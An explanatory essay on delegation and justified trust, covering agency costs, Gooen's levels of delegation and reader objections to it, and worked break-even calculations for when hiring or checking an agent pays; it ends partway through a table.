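# Justified trust and delegation: why handing work to others fails through too little or too much trust

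## What delegation, trust and justified trust mean

Delegation means letting another person, an organisation or a machine act or decide in one's place, with some discretion over how. Patients delegate to surgeons, shareholders to company managers, and parents to babysitters. Economists have mostly asked what such arrangements cost and lawyers what duties they create, while philosophers have asked what it means to trust the person given the work. The example of a homeowner who hires a builder to replace her kitchen is enough to introduce the terms used in all three fields.

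The homeowner is the principal, the person or body that hands over a task or decision. The builder is the agent, the one who takes it on. Both words were common-law terms long before economists adopted them. The classic economic definition comes from *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which describes an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages someone to perform a service that involves "delegating some decision making authority to the agent". Jensen and Meckling studied the managers and shareholders of large companies, but they thought the same problem arose in universities, unions and government bureaus, and even between two people writing a paper together. Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American statement of the common law, which requires both parties to agree to the arrangement and the agent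 to act subject to the principal's control. The economists' wider sense is more useful here because plenty of delegation happens without such an agreement.

### Discretion

Suppose the builder takes up the old floor and finds a rotten joist. The homeowner is on a flight and the contract does not mention joists, so the builder must use his own discretion. An agent's discretion is the range of choices it may make without asking.

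She could not avoid this however long she made her instructions, according to *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People* (Shemmer, 2025). In the paper's example, Limor asks Deedee to deliver a parcel to the Clarke family. The road may be blocked, the Clarkes may have moved to Dubai, or a frightened child may open the door and explain that her parents never came home last night. Limor cannot list every such case in advance. A catch-all rule such as "if anything goes wrong, bring it back to me" would also fail if Deedee discovered a time bomb attached to the parcel, with just enough time left to return it to Limor.

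A more ordinary reason to leave the agent some room is that people often hire an agent for his expertise, as the legal scholar Robert Sitkoff points out in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (2014), a study of the law that governs trustees, directors and others who hold power over someone else's affairs. An agent who may not apply that expertise to changing conditions can do less harm, but he is also less useful. For example, a builder who must phone the client before every cut works more slowly and costs more.

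Discretion still has limits. Shemmer considers several rules for an agent whose instructions have run out, including "do what is best for the principal" and "do what morality requires". He settles on roughly the rule that the agent should act as the principal would have wanted, given her aim, had she foreseen the situation. By that rule the builder should probably replace the joist, because a kitchen on a rotten floor is no use to her. But he should not fit marble worktops just because he thinks she would be happier with them. The philosopher Annette Baier gives a similar example in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He may mean well, but he has taken charge of something nobody entrusted to him.

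### Why people delegate, and what it costs

People delegate because they lack time, skill or reach. Sitkoff notes that no one has the skills to do everything for himself, and that every undertaking has an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else one could have done instead. The homeowner might manage the tiling herself, but she would lose six weekends, and she probably could not manage the gas pipes at all. Someone who wants forty kitchens replaced, such as a housing association, could not do the work alone even with every skill in the trade. Baier adds that people cannot sustain alone many of the things they value most, such as their health and their children's well-being. They have to let others come close enough to help, and anyone that close can also do damage.

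The difficulty begins with the agent knowing more than the person who hires him. Kolt separates what the agent knows before the hire from what he knows after it. Beforehand, the builder knows much better than the homeowner how good he is. Afterwards, he knows whether the wiring behind the plaster is sound, and she does not. Economists call the problem of hidden facts about the agent adverse selection, and the problem of his hidden conduct moral hazard.

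Jensen and Meckling sorted the resulting losses into three kinds, and called their sum agency costs:

- **Monitoring costs** fall on the principal. The term covers more than watching: it includes budget limits, rules and ways of paying that steer the agent's behaviour. The homeowner incurs them when she pays a surveyor to inspect the work or spends an evening drawing up a schedule of staged payments.
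- **Bonding costs** fall on the agent, who spends something to guarantee that he will not harm the principal, or that she will receive compensation if he does. A builder who buys an insurance-backed warranty is bonding himself (and will probably put part of the premium into his quote).
- **Residual loss** is what remains after sensible monitoring and bonding, because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones that would have served the principal best.

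Sitkoff illustrates residual loss with a numerical example from earlier writers on company law. An estate agent earns a 5 per cent commission. With $100 worth of extra effort he could raise the sale price by $1,000, but his share of the increase would be only $50, so he does not make the effort and the seller forgoes $950. The commission is meant to align their interests but does so only partly. If the estate agent bought the house himself, he would receive the whole gain from his effort, but few estate agents could carry that risk, and the seller would then depend on his honesty about what the house was worth.

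A principal should therefore not try to drive residual loss to zero. A homeowner who spends £500 on an inspection that prevents £200 of bad workmanship is £300 worse off. Checking is also less effective for some tasks than for others. Kolt notes that agency costs typically rise as the task becomes more complex and the agent's discretion widens. One reason, according to Sitkoff, is that a principal who hires an agent because she lacks the skill to do the work is also less able to judge it.

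The costs of delegating, in the broad sense, are everything the principal spends on finding, instructing, paying and checking an agent, plus the losses that remain because the agent is not the principal. This total includes agency costs as well as other costs, such as the builder's fee.

### Trust and mere reliance

The homeowner cannot write complete instructions or watch everything, so she must rely partly on what she expects of the builder. In delegation, trust is the principal's expectation that the agent will do a given task well and in her interest, together with a willingness to depend on that expectation.

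The words "a given task" matter because people rarely trust someone without qualification. Baier treats trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Other philosophers write that A trusts B to do X. The homeowner can trust the builder to lay a floor but not to advise her on her pension.

Trust also has two parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, people who trust someone with a task rely on that person to be both competent and willing to do it. Either part can fail without the other. A builder may be conscientious but not know how to support a wall, or be highly skilled but charge for oak and fit pine. A well-finished kitchen is good evidence of his skill, but weak evidence of how he behaves when nobody could catch him cheating.

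For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill, which means accepting that they could harm you while not expecting them to. She contrasts it with other kinds of reliance. In one example, somebody has poisoned goods on the shelves of a food shop. Customers may keep buying there because they count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, so they rely on the poisoners' fear without trusting the poisoners. In another, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily habits. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Similarly, a homeowner who fills the kitchen with cameras and writes a penalty into every clause of the contract is relying mainly on the builder's fear of losing money. Past some threshold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the more she monitors and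 constrains him, the less she trusts him.

Philosophers dispute whether the agent's motive matters in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* asks whether trust is only optimism that the other person will take care of things as entrusted, or also requires optimism about why he will. Critics of Baier reply that people often trust strangers without assuming any goodwill. The political theorist Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest instead. In his account, the trustworthy person treats the other's interests as part of his own because he wants the relationship to continue. Critics object that this describes someone who is merely reliable, and who might be treating you well for reasons that would upset you if you knew them.

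An account of delegation doesn't need to settle this dispute. Goodwill can mean here a disposition to act in the principal's interest, whatever the reason for it. A builder who likes his client and a builder who wants to protect his reputation in the village may both lay a sound floor. Their motives become important when circumstances change. If the second builder is about to retire to Spain, his reputation in the village is no longer much reason to expect good work.

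Trust is the principal's attitude toward the agent. It may not match the agent's trustworthiness, which is how competent and well disposed he actually is for the task.

### What makes trust justified

Trust is justified when the principal's evidence about the agent supports it. For a builder, that evidence might include finished jobs, former clients' accounts, a trade qualification and what he stands to lose by cheating. On Hardin's account, a person who trusts rationally roughly estimates how likely the other is to prove trustworthy and corrects the estimate as new evidence arrives. Evidence can therefore justify a lot of trust or only a little, and a client may have enough evidence to trust a builder's plastering before having enough to trust his invoices.

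Some philosophers think it asks too much to require people to state their reasons for trusting, because those reasons are often too many and too subtle to put into words. An experienced site manager, for example, may judge a bricklayer correctly in ten minutes without being able to explain how. On this view, trust is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets such judgements right. This seems to describe many good judgements fairly, but it is less satisfactory as advice to a homeowner about to hand over £30,000. She has no track record of making such judgements, and most people would expect her to be able to give reasons.

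Whichever account one prefers, justified trust can still turn out to be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust "justified" when it rests on good evidence and "well-grounded" when the person trusted is in fact trustworthy. Suppose our homeowner visits three of the builder's earlier kitchens, speaks to their owners and checks his insurance, but he disappears with her deposit because of hidden gambling debts. Her trust was justified, because she had good evidence for it. Her neighbour pays cash in advance to a man who knocked on the door that morning, and gets a beautiful kitchen. He was reckless even though the man proved trustworthy, and if he makes a habit of hiring this way, he will presumably lose his money before long.

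Overtrust and undertrust are factual errors about what an agent will deliver. Overtrust, a term from research on automation, means expecting better than the agent will deliver, and undertrust means expecting worse than it would deliver. The homeowner with the vanished deposit overtrusted, although her trust was justified. Someone who turns away an honest newcomer because he has no references undertrusts him, and that caution may be justified too. Undertrust doesn't always lead to refusal. A principal can hire a good builder and then supervise him so closely that he works no better than a bad one.

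People tend to blur the two standards in everyday talk. *Trust*, an essay hosted by Rivier University, starts from the observation that people can be too trusting or not trusting enough, compared with an amount that seems right or justified either at the time or in retrospect. The two judgments can differ because a principal has only her evidence at the time and later learns something about how the agent behaved.

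One bad result does not prove overtrust. Suppose nine in ten of a builder's kitchens turn out well, and a homeowner put her chance of a good one at 90 per cent. If hers turns out badly, she was unlucky rather than overtrusting, because her estimate matched his success rate. If she had put the chance at 99 per cent, she would have overtrusted him even if the kitchen had turned out perfectly. In practice, the success rate is hard to observe. Sitkoff notes that when a house fails to sell, the owner can seldom tell whether the estate agent was idle, the price was too high or the market was slumping.

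Four views of delegation differ over how much it depends on justified trust. The researcher Ozzie Gooen argued in 2021 that delegation works only if the principal has justified trust in the agent and the benefits of delegating outweigh the drawbacks. A rival view, common in economics and law, is that well-designed incentives and checks can replace trust. Some philosophers hold that we must sometimes trust people before we have evidence that they are trustworthy, because trusting them can help make them so. The most cautious view is that people should delegate only work they could do themselves, because otherwise they cannot judge the result.

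## The claim that delegation needs justified trust

The case for making justified trust a condition of delegation comes from *Improve delegation abilities today, delegate heavily tomorrow* (Gooen, 2021), a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how money and effort can do the most good. Gooen called the post a "very quickly written rant". He published it on 11 November 2021, and readers argued with him in the comments for the next five days. The post leaves much unsaid, but it covers both too much and too little trust in one scheme, and some of the comments anticipate the rival views.

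### Four levels of delegation

Gooen sorts delegation into four levels and illustrates each with a house and a charity.

| Level | A house | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | You lay the bricks yourself | You give food to a homeless person |
| Medium | You hire a team to build it | You donate to a nonprofit that feeds homeless people |
| High | You tell an assistant that you want a house, and the assistant chooses a plan and a team | You donate to a fund that passes money on to such nonprofits |
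| Very high | You ask the assistant to make your life better, and the assistant decides that a house is the best way | You donate to a fund that does whatever it finds useful, which sometimes means helping homeless people |

At each higher level, the principal hands over a different kind of choice. At the medium level, she still decides that she wants a house, what kind, and who will build it. At the high level, the assistant chooses the plan and the builders, and at the very high level he also chooses the aim. The kitchen builder had no authority to choose marble worktops, but they might be a reasonable choice for an agent she has asked to make her life better.

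She also needs different evidence, although the post does not discuss this. She can judge a building team by looking at its earlier houses, but to judge an assistant who decides that she needs a house, she would have to know how well he understands her. Even if the house were well built, she would not know whether a shorter journey to work would have made her happier.

Gooen wants people to move up the levels because there is always more to do than anyone can do alone, and because agents who take on a lot of similar work achieve economies of scale. He points to companies whose teams carry out bold projects with little oversight, and to countries with little corruption. By contrast, he thinks the United States government can do little because Americans do not trust it much and so keep it at a low level of delegation. Moving up usually means giving up some control. Someone who hires a construction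 crew has less say over the type of brick, and someone who gives to a fund that supports other funds hands over very broad authority.

Delegation tends to break down at some point as people move to higher levels of it, through either undertrust or overtrust. Gooen thinks most altruists either stay around the medium level or leap without justification to the very high one, for instance by giving to a single politician or a cult that is supposed to fix everything. He says a few stay at the lowest level, and mentions millionaires who lay bricks for houses themselves.

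He also remarked that he saw little literature at this level of abstraction, but some existed. Two decades earlier, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, had called trust the "mental counter-part of delegation" and listed the problems caused by too much or too little of it. A principal with too much confidence picks an unreliable agent, fails to check on him, or leaves him to make plans that are beyond him. One with too little confidence passes over good partners and keeps waiting for more proof. If she does delegate, she wastes time and causes conflict by checking too often, and she specifies the task so tightly that the agent cannot use his intelligence or local knowledge.

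Gooen often hears that nobody can trust the authorities and that people should think for themselves. He has some sympathy with this but thinks it focuses on the wrong question. He cares more about the Pareto frontier, the set of best available trade-offs, where getting more of one thing means accepting less of another. Here the trade-off is presumably between how much people delegate and how safely they can do it. On that reading, "think for yourself" is advice to stay at the cautious end of the frontier, whereas he would rather move the whole frontier outwards. A public record of every builder's past jobs would do this on a small scale, because homeowners could leave more to their builders without running more risk.

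### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. There is more worthwhile work than principals can do themselves, and handing over more of it, at higher levels, would bring large benefits if agents did it well.
2. Delegation works well only if the principal has justified trust in the agent.
3. Delegation works well only if its benefits exceed its costs.
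4. Much delegation fails, or never starts, because principals undertrust or overtrust their agents.
5. People can increase the amount of justified trust.
6. They should therefore improve their ability to delegate now, and delegate more as it improves.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute in general, though Gooen himself gave an exception in the comments. Deciding where charitable money should go is hard work, and professional funders have little time, so a donor who does some of that work herself may increase the total amount done.

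Premise 3 is almost true by definition, since nobody would say a delegation worked well if its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Premise 4 is an empirical claim, which the post supports only with impressions. Low trust in the American government counts as undertrust only if the government would do better than people expect, and the post does not argue that it would.

Premise 5 has the least support. After publication, Gooen changed the title to make clear that improvement should come before heavier delegation. A reader posting as tamgent replied that the new title was confusing because the post hardly discussed how anyone might improve, and Gooen agreed. His replies mention monitoring, evaluation and transparency, but he did not work out how an agent might use them to earn justified trust.

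### Lucky delegations

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is false as a claim about every delegation. The neighbour who paid cash in advance to a man at her door had no evidence about him, and she got a beautiful kitchen.

The premise could still hold if "justified" means "well-grounded" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sense, since the neighbour's man did prove trustworthy. But it would then mean little more than that delegation works when the agent is good, and a principal cannot use that as advice before the work starts.

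A better repair keeps the ordinary meaning and applies the premise to a practice of delegating. Suppose six in ten of the tradesmen who knock on doors do sound work. A housing association that hires them unseen will get good kitchens about six times in ten, however confident its managers feel, because it isn't selecting for quality. If the managers first inspect the tradesmen's earlier jobs and reject some of them on that basis, they will do better than six in ten, provided the inspections are some guide to quality. A single good kitchen could come from either practice, but the difference would probably show after forty.

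Even this version needs a qualification, because delegation can be reliable when the person delegating has no evidence of her own. In a town that licenses its builders strictly and strikes off the bad ones, a newcomer who hires the first name in the directory will nearly always do well, even if she has never heard of the licensing. The licensing board has the evidence, and she benefits from it. If the board grew lax, she would have no reason to choose builders differently until something went wrong.

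So a more defensible premise 2 would be that a practice of delegating succeeds reliably only if someone has evidence that distinguishes good agents from bad ones, or if bad agents are rare. This is weaker than Gooen's version but still supports most of his argument, because licensing boards seldom cover the higher levels of delegation, and a principal who wants to use those levels usually has to find the evidence herself.

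### Whether the two conditions are really one

If an agent might cheat, the expected loss from cheating is one of the costs of delegating. An untrustworthy agent may then fail premise 3 anyway, which would make premise 2 redundant. Gooen's later *Delegation Accounting*, part of a website on delegation that he published in 2025, counts possible theft as an expense in this way. In its example, Alice is due $1,000 from the buyer of a gem and pays a courier, Bob, $50 to deliver it. She estimates a 2 per cent chance that he loses the gem and a 1 per cent chance that he steals it, so her expected losses are $20 and $10. Subtracting these and the fee from the price leaves $920, the net value of the delegation.

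But the chances Alice writes down may differ from the real ones. The cost condition is about the real payoff, meaning what hiring Bob would bring on average given how he actually behaves. The trust condition is about whether Alice's choice tracks that payoff.

To see the two come apart, suppose Alice could deliver the gem herself without risk, but would lose a day that is worth $200 to her. She would then keep $800, so at first sight Bob is the better choice. If he would really steal the gem one time in five, however, hiring him brings only $730 on average. Alice still has $920 in her ledger, so she hires him and is worse off. Now suppose Bob is as honest as she first assumed, but a false rumour leads her to put the chance of theft at one in five. Hiring him would bring $920, but she expects $730 and makes the trip herself. In this second case the benefits of delegating exceed the costs and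 the delegation still does not happen. (The same figures also determine how likely good performance must be before delegating pays at all.)

A principal can also judge the agent correctly and still delegate when she should not. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe someone who evaluates the agent accurately but is too ready to take risks, which they count as a form of over-confidence. If Alice knew about the one-in-five chance of theft and handed over the gem anyway, better evidence about Bob would not help her.

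The conditions affect each other because gathering evidence about an agent costs money, just as inspecting his work does. Castelfranchi and Falcone propose that a principal should stop collecting evidence when the next piece seems likely to be worth less to her decision than it costs. By that standard, trust is justified when she has enough evidence for the decision at hand, which may be very little if the task is cheap and reversible.

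In a second version of the gem example in *Delegation Accounting*, Alice hands the delivery to a manager, Xavier, who chooses the courier. His fee is $100 and her expected loss is $33, so the delegation is now worth $867 to her. That is $53 less than in the first version, which gives a rough idea of what it costs her to avoid dealing with couriers. She now has to trust Xavier's judgment of people she never meets.

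### What the first readers objected

Michael Große, one of the first to comment, gives to GiveDirectly, a charity that transfers money to very poor people, rather than to one of the EA Funds, whose managers choose what to support. He attributed his reluctance to use a fund to a desire for "control" and "defensibility". He could easily explain to somebody else why he had given money to the very poor, but he would find it much harder to explain what a fund was doing with his money and why that was a good idea. Gooen replied that he wanted a future in which more giving went through something like a really solid version of the funds, and that he was not ranking the two options as they stood.

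This answers only part of the objection. Some people prefer to make a decision themselves even when an agent would make it better. Experiments can measure this preference, and a better fund would not remove it. Defensibility is a more serious problem for premise 2. A donor spending her own money needs only enough evidence to satisfy herself, but a charity's finance officer must also have evidence that will satisfy an auditor. The officer may be right to stay at a lower level of delegation until she has it, even if she is privately sure that the agent is good.

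A reader posting as Khorton also chose charities directly, but used recommendations from GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities. Khorton had in effect delegated much of the research and kept the decision. Khorton granted that funds might coordinate better and have fresher information, but objected to slower payments, extra bank fees and values that would never match exactly. Khorton also wanted to be able to double-check the work, because some of the assumptions about deworming programmes seemed "absolutely ludicrous", and worried that a fund might suddenly drop a good charity and leave it short of money. Gooen answered this last worry by saying that proper funding work includes talking to charities and keeping commitments to them.

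He did not address the point about double-checking, although it is probably the stronger one. Checking would catch an expensive mistake if Khorton was right about deworming, but if the specialists were right, a donor who overruled them would make her giving worse. A donor can tell who was right only if she understands the subject fairly well. The view that people should delegate only what they could do themselves starts from this problem.

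Große also thought that growing delegation creates more opportunities for corruption. Gooen believed that monitoring, evaluation and transparency could keep corruption low. His impression was that Amazon, for example, runs pretty effectively, and that capable chief executives who want to stamp out corruption often manage it. Amazon seems an odd example, though, since competition and close monitoring might explain its effectiveness without much trust.

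Große added that, for the time being, he was not very worried about corruption inside effective altruism itself. That view looked less secure after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. In *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA*, a long-standing member complained that the movement had not been very successful at fostering transparency and accountability, and that many of its organisations had begun as informal groups of like-minded people with little experience. The writer claimed no inside knowledge, so this is weak evidence about any particular organisation. But if the description is accurate, members may have trusted each other because they shared an outlook, when they needed evidence of how people handled money.

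Another reader, Davidmanheim, argued that people should instead start by getting better at showing whether a delegation has gone well. Trust in government is low, but governments are also bad at demonstrating that they do a good job, so they have little reason to try very hard. Existing controls are mostly layers of bureaucracy that prevent rule-breaking. In his view, these address only a small part of doing the job well and are so burdensome that good delegation becomes nearly impossible. Gooen agreed and said he wanted better accountability and transparency, among other improvements. Davidmanheim replied that accountability usually concerns whether an agent has cheated, whereas he was asking for proof that the agent is trying hard to do what the principal wants.

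The distinction matters for premise 5. A builder's receipts can show that he did not pocket the deposit, but not that he looked for a cheaper way to move the sink. If Davidmanheim is right, principals cannot create enough justified trust just by investigating harder, because agents also have to find ways to show their effort and intentions.

### Limiting what the agent can do

On the 2025 website, Gooen shifted the emphasis from choosing trustworthy agents to limiting the harm that any agent can do. He explains in *About This Site* that he produced about 100,000 words in a few days with substantial help from Claude, an AI language model, and that experts have not extensively reviewed the text. He describes the numbers as illustrative, and the general idea does not depend on them.

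In *Introduction* he defines Delegation Risk as the expected cost of the things that could go wrong:

Delegation Risk = Σ P(harm) × Damage(harm)

To calculate it, the principal lists the possible harms, multiplies the probability of each by the damage it would do, and adds up the results (Σ means "sum"). *Core Concepts* gives the example of an employee who may write cheques. A clerical error has a probability of 1 in 100 and would cost $1,000, so it contributes $10. An unauthorised payment of $50,000, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, contributes $50. A fraud of $500,000, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, contributes another $50. The total is $110, which the employer can compare with what she gains from letting the employee write cheques.

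Most of that $110 comes from events she will probably never see, so her experience is a poor guide to it. If the true chance of fraud were 2 in 10,000, the total would rise to $160, and no ordinary employer could tell the difference from her records. *Introduction* concedes that the result is only as accurate as the estimates.

The formula is more useful for comparing ways to make a delegation safer. In *A Walk-Through*, Alice sends Bob across town with $1,000 in cash, then considers putting the money in a locked bag that only the recipient can open.

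| Possible harm | Damage | Expected cost with loose cash | Expected cost with a locked bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob loses the money | $1,000 | $20 (2%) | $20 (2%) |
| Bob steals the money | $1,000 | $10 (1%) | $1 (0.1%) |
| Bob arrives late | $200 | $10 (5%) | $10 (5%) |
| Bob delivers only part of it | $500 | $2.50 (0.5%) | $0 (0%) |
| Total | | $42.50 | $31 |

The bag saves Alice $11.50 per delivery, and Bob is exactly as honest as before. (In the next step of the example Alice adds a GPS tracker. The page gives a new total of $16.50, but the figures behind it come to $15.50, so the warning about lack of review seems fair.)

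A principal who cannot be sure of an agent can still limit its access and the damage it can do, and have someone check its work. Gooen suggests in *Introduction* that the principal may not need perfect trust in any one agent if no single agent has enough power to cause a catastrophe and others can contain its failures. He compares this to the separation of powers in a constitution and to safety engineering in nuclear plants. He notes that financial institutions have used similar methods with more mixed results.

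This calls for another change to premise 2. The principal needs a justified estimate of how the whole arrangement will turn out, which depends only partly on the agent's trustworthiness. Alice needs to know less about Bob if he can do less with the money. In 2000, Castelfranchi and Falcone similarly wrote that delegation requires less trust in the agent when circumstances are safe and reliable. But they objected to describing contracts and surveillance as replacements for trust, because they thought a principal who uses them is relying on another kind of trust. Alice has to believe that the lock is strong and that Bob has no copy of the key, and she needs evidence for both.

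Limits can also take away what makes an agent useful. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues argue that when people hand decisions to AI systems, rational delegation has to balance how well the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the acts available to it. The locked bag narrows Bob's reach but hardly makes him less useful, because a courier doesn't need to open it. But a builder who isn't allowed to lift the floorboards won't find the rotten joist underneath.

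The conflict is sharpest at the very high level of delegation. A fund that does whatever it finds useful must be free to send money to places the donor has never considered. If she restricts it to a list of approved charities, she is most of the way back to the medium level. Giving the fund only a tenth of her budget would cap her losses, but she would still depend on its judgment for that tenth.

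## When delegating pays and what each error costs

A principal need not be certain of an agent before she hires him. How sure she must be depends on what she would gain if he did well and lose if he did badly. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82), the sociologist James Coleman compared the decision to a bet and worked out the odds at which it is worth taking. He returned to the subject in *Foundations of social theory* (1990). The strongest case for justified trust uses his condition, with a term added for the cost of making the arrangement.

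### Trust as a bet

One of Coleman's examples comes from a book about merchant bankers. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the London bank Hambros. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his repaired ship without a payment of £200,000, and a weekend in dock would cost him at least £20,000. The manager who took the call arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract. Hambros could expect more of the shipowner's business if he repaid the money, but would lose £200,000 if he did not.

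Coleman writes P for the chance that the other person proves trustworthy, G for the gain if he does, and L for the loss if he does not. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should trust him when

P / (1 − P) > L / G

which is the same as P > L / (G + L). If the shipowner's future business was worth £10,000 to Hambros, for instance, the manager needed to be about 95 per cent sure of him. The manager himself described such a decision as "a simple mathematical equation with one unknown quantity: Will it work out?" Coleman points out that the gain was uncertain too, since nobody could say exactly how much business would follow.

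Researchers study trust with a game that has the same structure. Raub's *Rational Models* (2017) describes a version in which Eve has 20 points, which she can keep or pass to Adam. If she passes them on, the experimenter triples them, and Adam either splits the 60 points equally or keeps them all. Eve stands to gain 10 points or lose 20, so she should pass them on only if she thinks the chance of a split is greater than two in three. She has to estimate that chance separately. If she assumes that Adam cares only about his own points and will never meet her again, she should put it at zero and keep her 20.

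Doctors reason similarly about treatment. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria is not very likely, because the disease can kill and they need to act quickly. They want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is toxic.

### Adding the overhead

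Coleman's condition leaves out what it costs to set up the arrangement. Suppose the principal spends an amount c on this whether or not the agent does well, and measure G and L against doing the task herself. If p is the chance of good performance, delegating brings her on average

pG − (1 − p)L − c

and this is above zero when

p > (L + c) / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. When c is larger than G, it exceeds 1 and no agent is good enough. This happens, for example, when explaining a ten-minute job to somebody else would take an hour.

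The formula also applies to Alice and her gem. The courier charges $50 and would save her a day worth $200, but she would be $800 worse off if the gem never arrived. She should use him only if the gem has more than an 85 per cent chance of arriving.

In a fuller example with invented figures, a landlady needs the shower in her flat resealed before new tenants move in. If she hires a handyman and he does the job well, she will be £100 better off than if she had done it herself, after paying him and counting the value of her free Saturday. If he does it badly, water will leak into the flat below and she will be £400 worse off. Finding him, explaining the job and getting the keys to him also takes £20 worth of her time either way. She breaks even if the probability that he does the job well is (400 + 20) / (100 + 400), or 0.84.

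### Which mistakes cost money

Suppose the handyman would do such a job well 95 times in 100. Hiring him is then worth £55 on average, which is £95 of expected gain minus £20 of expected loss and £20 of overhead. If the landlady undertrusts him and does the job herself, she gives up that £55. If he would do it well only 70 times in 100 and she overtrusts him enough to hire him, she loses £70 on average.

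But a mistaken belief about him costs nothing unless it puts her on the wrong side of 0.84.

| His true chance of doing well | What she believes | What she does | Average cost of her mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | Hires him | None |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | Does it herself | £55 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | Does it herself | None |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | Does it herself | None |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | Hires him | £70 |

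In the top row, she undertrusts him by nine points and still gets the full £55. She still needs to be careful, because she will use the same belief again. For another job with a break-even probability of 0.90, her estimate of 0.86 would lead her to turn away a man she ought to hire. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) uses a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish to value accuracy when a person does not yet know which decisions she will face. A less accurate estimate is more likely to lead her to a wrong choice, and she can measure the expected loss by averaging over the choices that may come up.

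The landlady should therefore be willing to pay for evidence about the handyman. Coleman observes that people look for information that moves their estimate as far as possible from the critical point, in either direction. Say she thinks this handyman is equally likely to be a 0.95 man or a 0.70 man. Her overall estimate is 0.825, just below the critical point, so she would do the job herself. If a former client could tell her for certain which he was, half the time she would hire a good man and make £55, so the answer is worth up to £27.50 to her. The word of a client who recommends nine in ten of the good ones, but also three in ten of the bad ones, is worth only about £14. If nothing the client said could change her mind, she has no reason to call. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies the same rule to medical tests, which are useful only if the result is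 likely to influence what the doctor does.

On a single job in this example, overtrust can do more damage than undertrust, because refusing a perfect handyman forgoes £80, whereas hiring a hopeless one costs £420. That doesn't necessarily mean the landlady should err on the side of refusing, since which error is worse depends on who is available as well as on G and L. If four in five local handymen succeed 95% of the time and the rest succeed 70% of the time, hiring one at random earns her £30 a job on average, while refusing them all earns her nothing. If the two kinds are equally common, hiring at random loses her £7.50 a job on average. Survey evidence suggests that both errors cost people income.

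Undertrust is harder to notice, though. A landlady who trusts too much finds out when the neighbour below calls to complain, while one who does the job herself never learns that she could have had her Saturday free. The agent she turns away also bears part of the loss. Coleman describes about a hundred makers of musical instruments around Nuremberg. Many had had painful experiences with apprentices, and nearly all had decided to let their crafts die with them rather than train another. They may have been right about most young people, but anyone who would have made a good apprentice still lost the chance to learn a trade, and an instrument maker's G and L do not include that loss.

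### When a check is worth its price

A principal can also lower the odds she needs by limiting what she could lose, as Alice did with her locked bag. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer baled a stranger's hay just before it rained, expecting that the man would help him some day. The farmer ran the baler himself, which kept the risk of damage to it small.

The landlady could pay a plumber £15 to test the shower before the tenants arrive. If the seal is bad, fixing it then costs her £100 instead of £400. The test raises her overhead to £35 and lowers the break-even probability to (100 + 35) / (100 + 100), or 0.675. Hiring the handyman, who has a 0.70 chance of doing the job well, would have lost her £70 on average without the test. With it, she gains £5 on average.

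The test saves £300 each time the job is bad, so its expected saving is £300 × (1 − p), which is more than £15 only while p is below 0.95. Below 0.675 she should do the job herself, between 0.675 and 0.95 she should hire him and check the work, and above 0.95 she should hire him without checking. Medicine has a similar pair of limits, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* attributes to Pauker and Kassirer. The doctor neither tests nor treats when the probability of disease is below the lower limit, and treats without testing when it is above the upper one.

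Undertrust can now lead to needless checking. If the handyman's reliability is 0.99 but the landlady thinks it is 0.90, she pays for the test and averages £63 a job instead of £75. She may not think of herself as distrustful, because she hired the right person, but she loses £480 over forty jobs. Overtrust can lead her to skip a check she should have made. If she thinks a handyman's reliability is 0.97 when it is 0.90, and skips the test, she averages £30 a job instead of £45.

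A check can cost more than the invoice. If waiting for the plumber delays the tenants and costs her another £10, the test is worth doing only up to about 0.92.

All these calculations assume that the person who decides also bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a case where someone else bears it. A worker can do a task himself, pass it to an AI system, or pass it on and check the result. A tiny difference in his ability to spot errors can change which option he chooses. At the point where he switches, both options are worth about the same to him, but his employer may lose a lot from the change.

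In their illustrative settings, the AI system is right 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. If the worker cannot spot the system's errors and the effort of doing the task himself reduces his payoff by 2.5, he delegates, because he can expect 3.1 from handing the task over and only 2.0 from doing it himself. The employer's expected payoff, which includes only three-tenths of the reduction for the worker's effort, falls from 6.75 to 4.9. The worker does not trust the system too much, since he knows that it makes more mistakes than he does, but he delegates because most of the damage falls on the employer.

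### Why more discretion needs more trust

The landlady might go further and let the handyman decide what the flat needs and buy materials on her account. She gains £300 if he judges well but loses £2,700 if he judges badly, for example by ripping out a sound bathroom. With the same £20 of overhead, this arrangement beats doing everything herself when p is above about 0.907, and beats hiring him just for the shower, without a check, when p is above 0.92.

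| Chance of doing well | Shower only | Shower only, with the £15 test | Wider discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −£70 | £5 | −£620 |
| 0.84 | £0 | £33 | −£200 |
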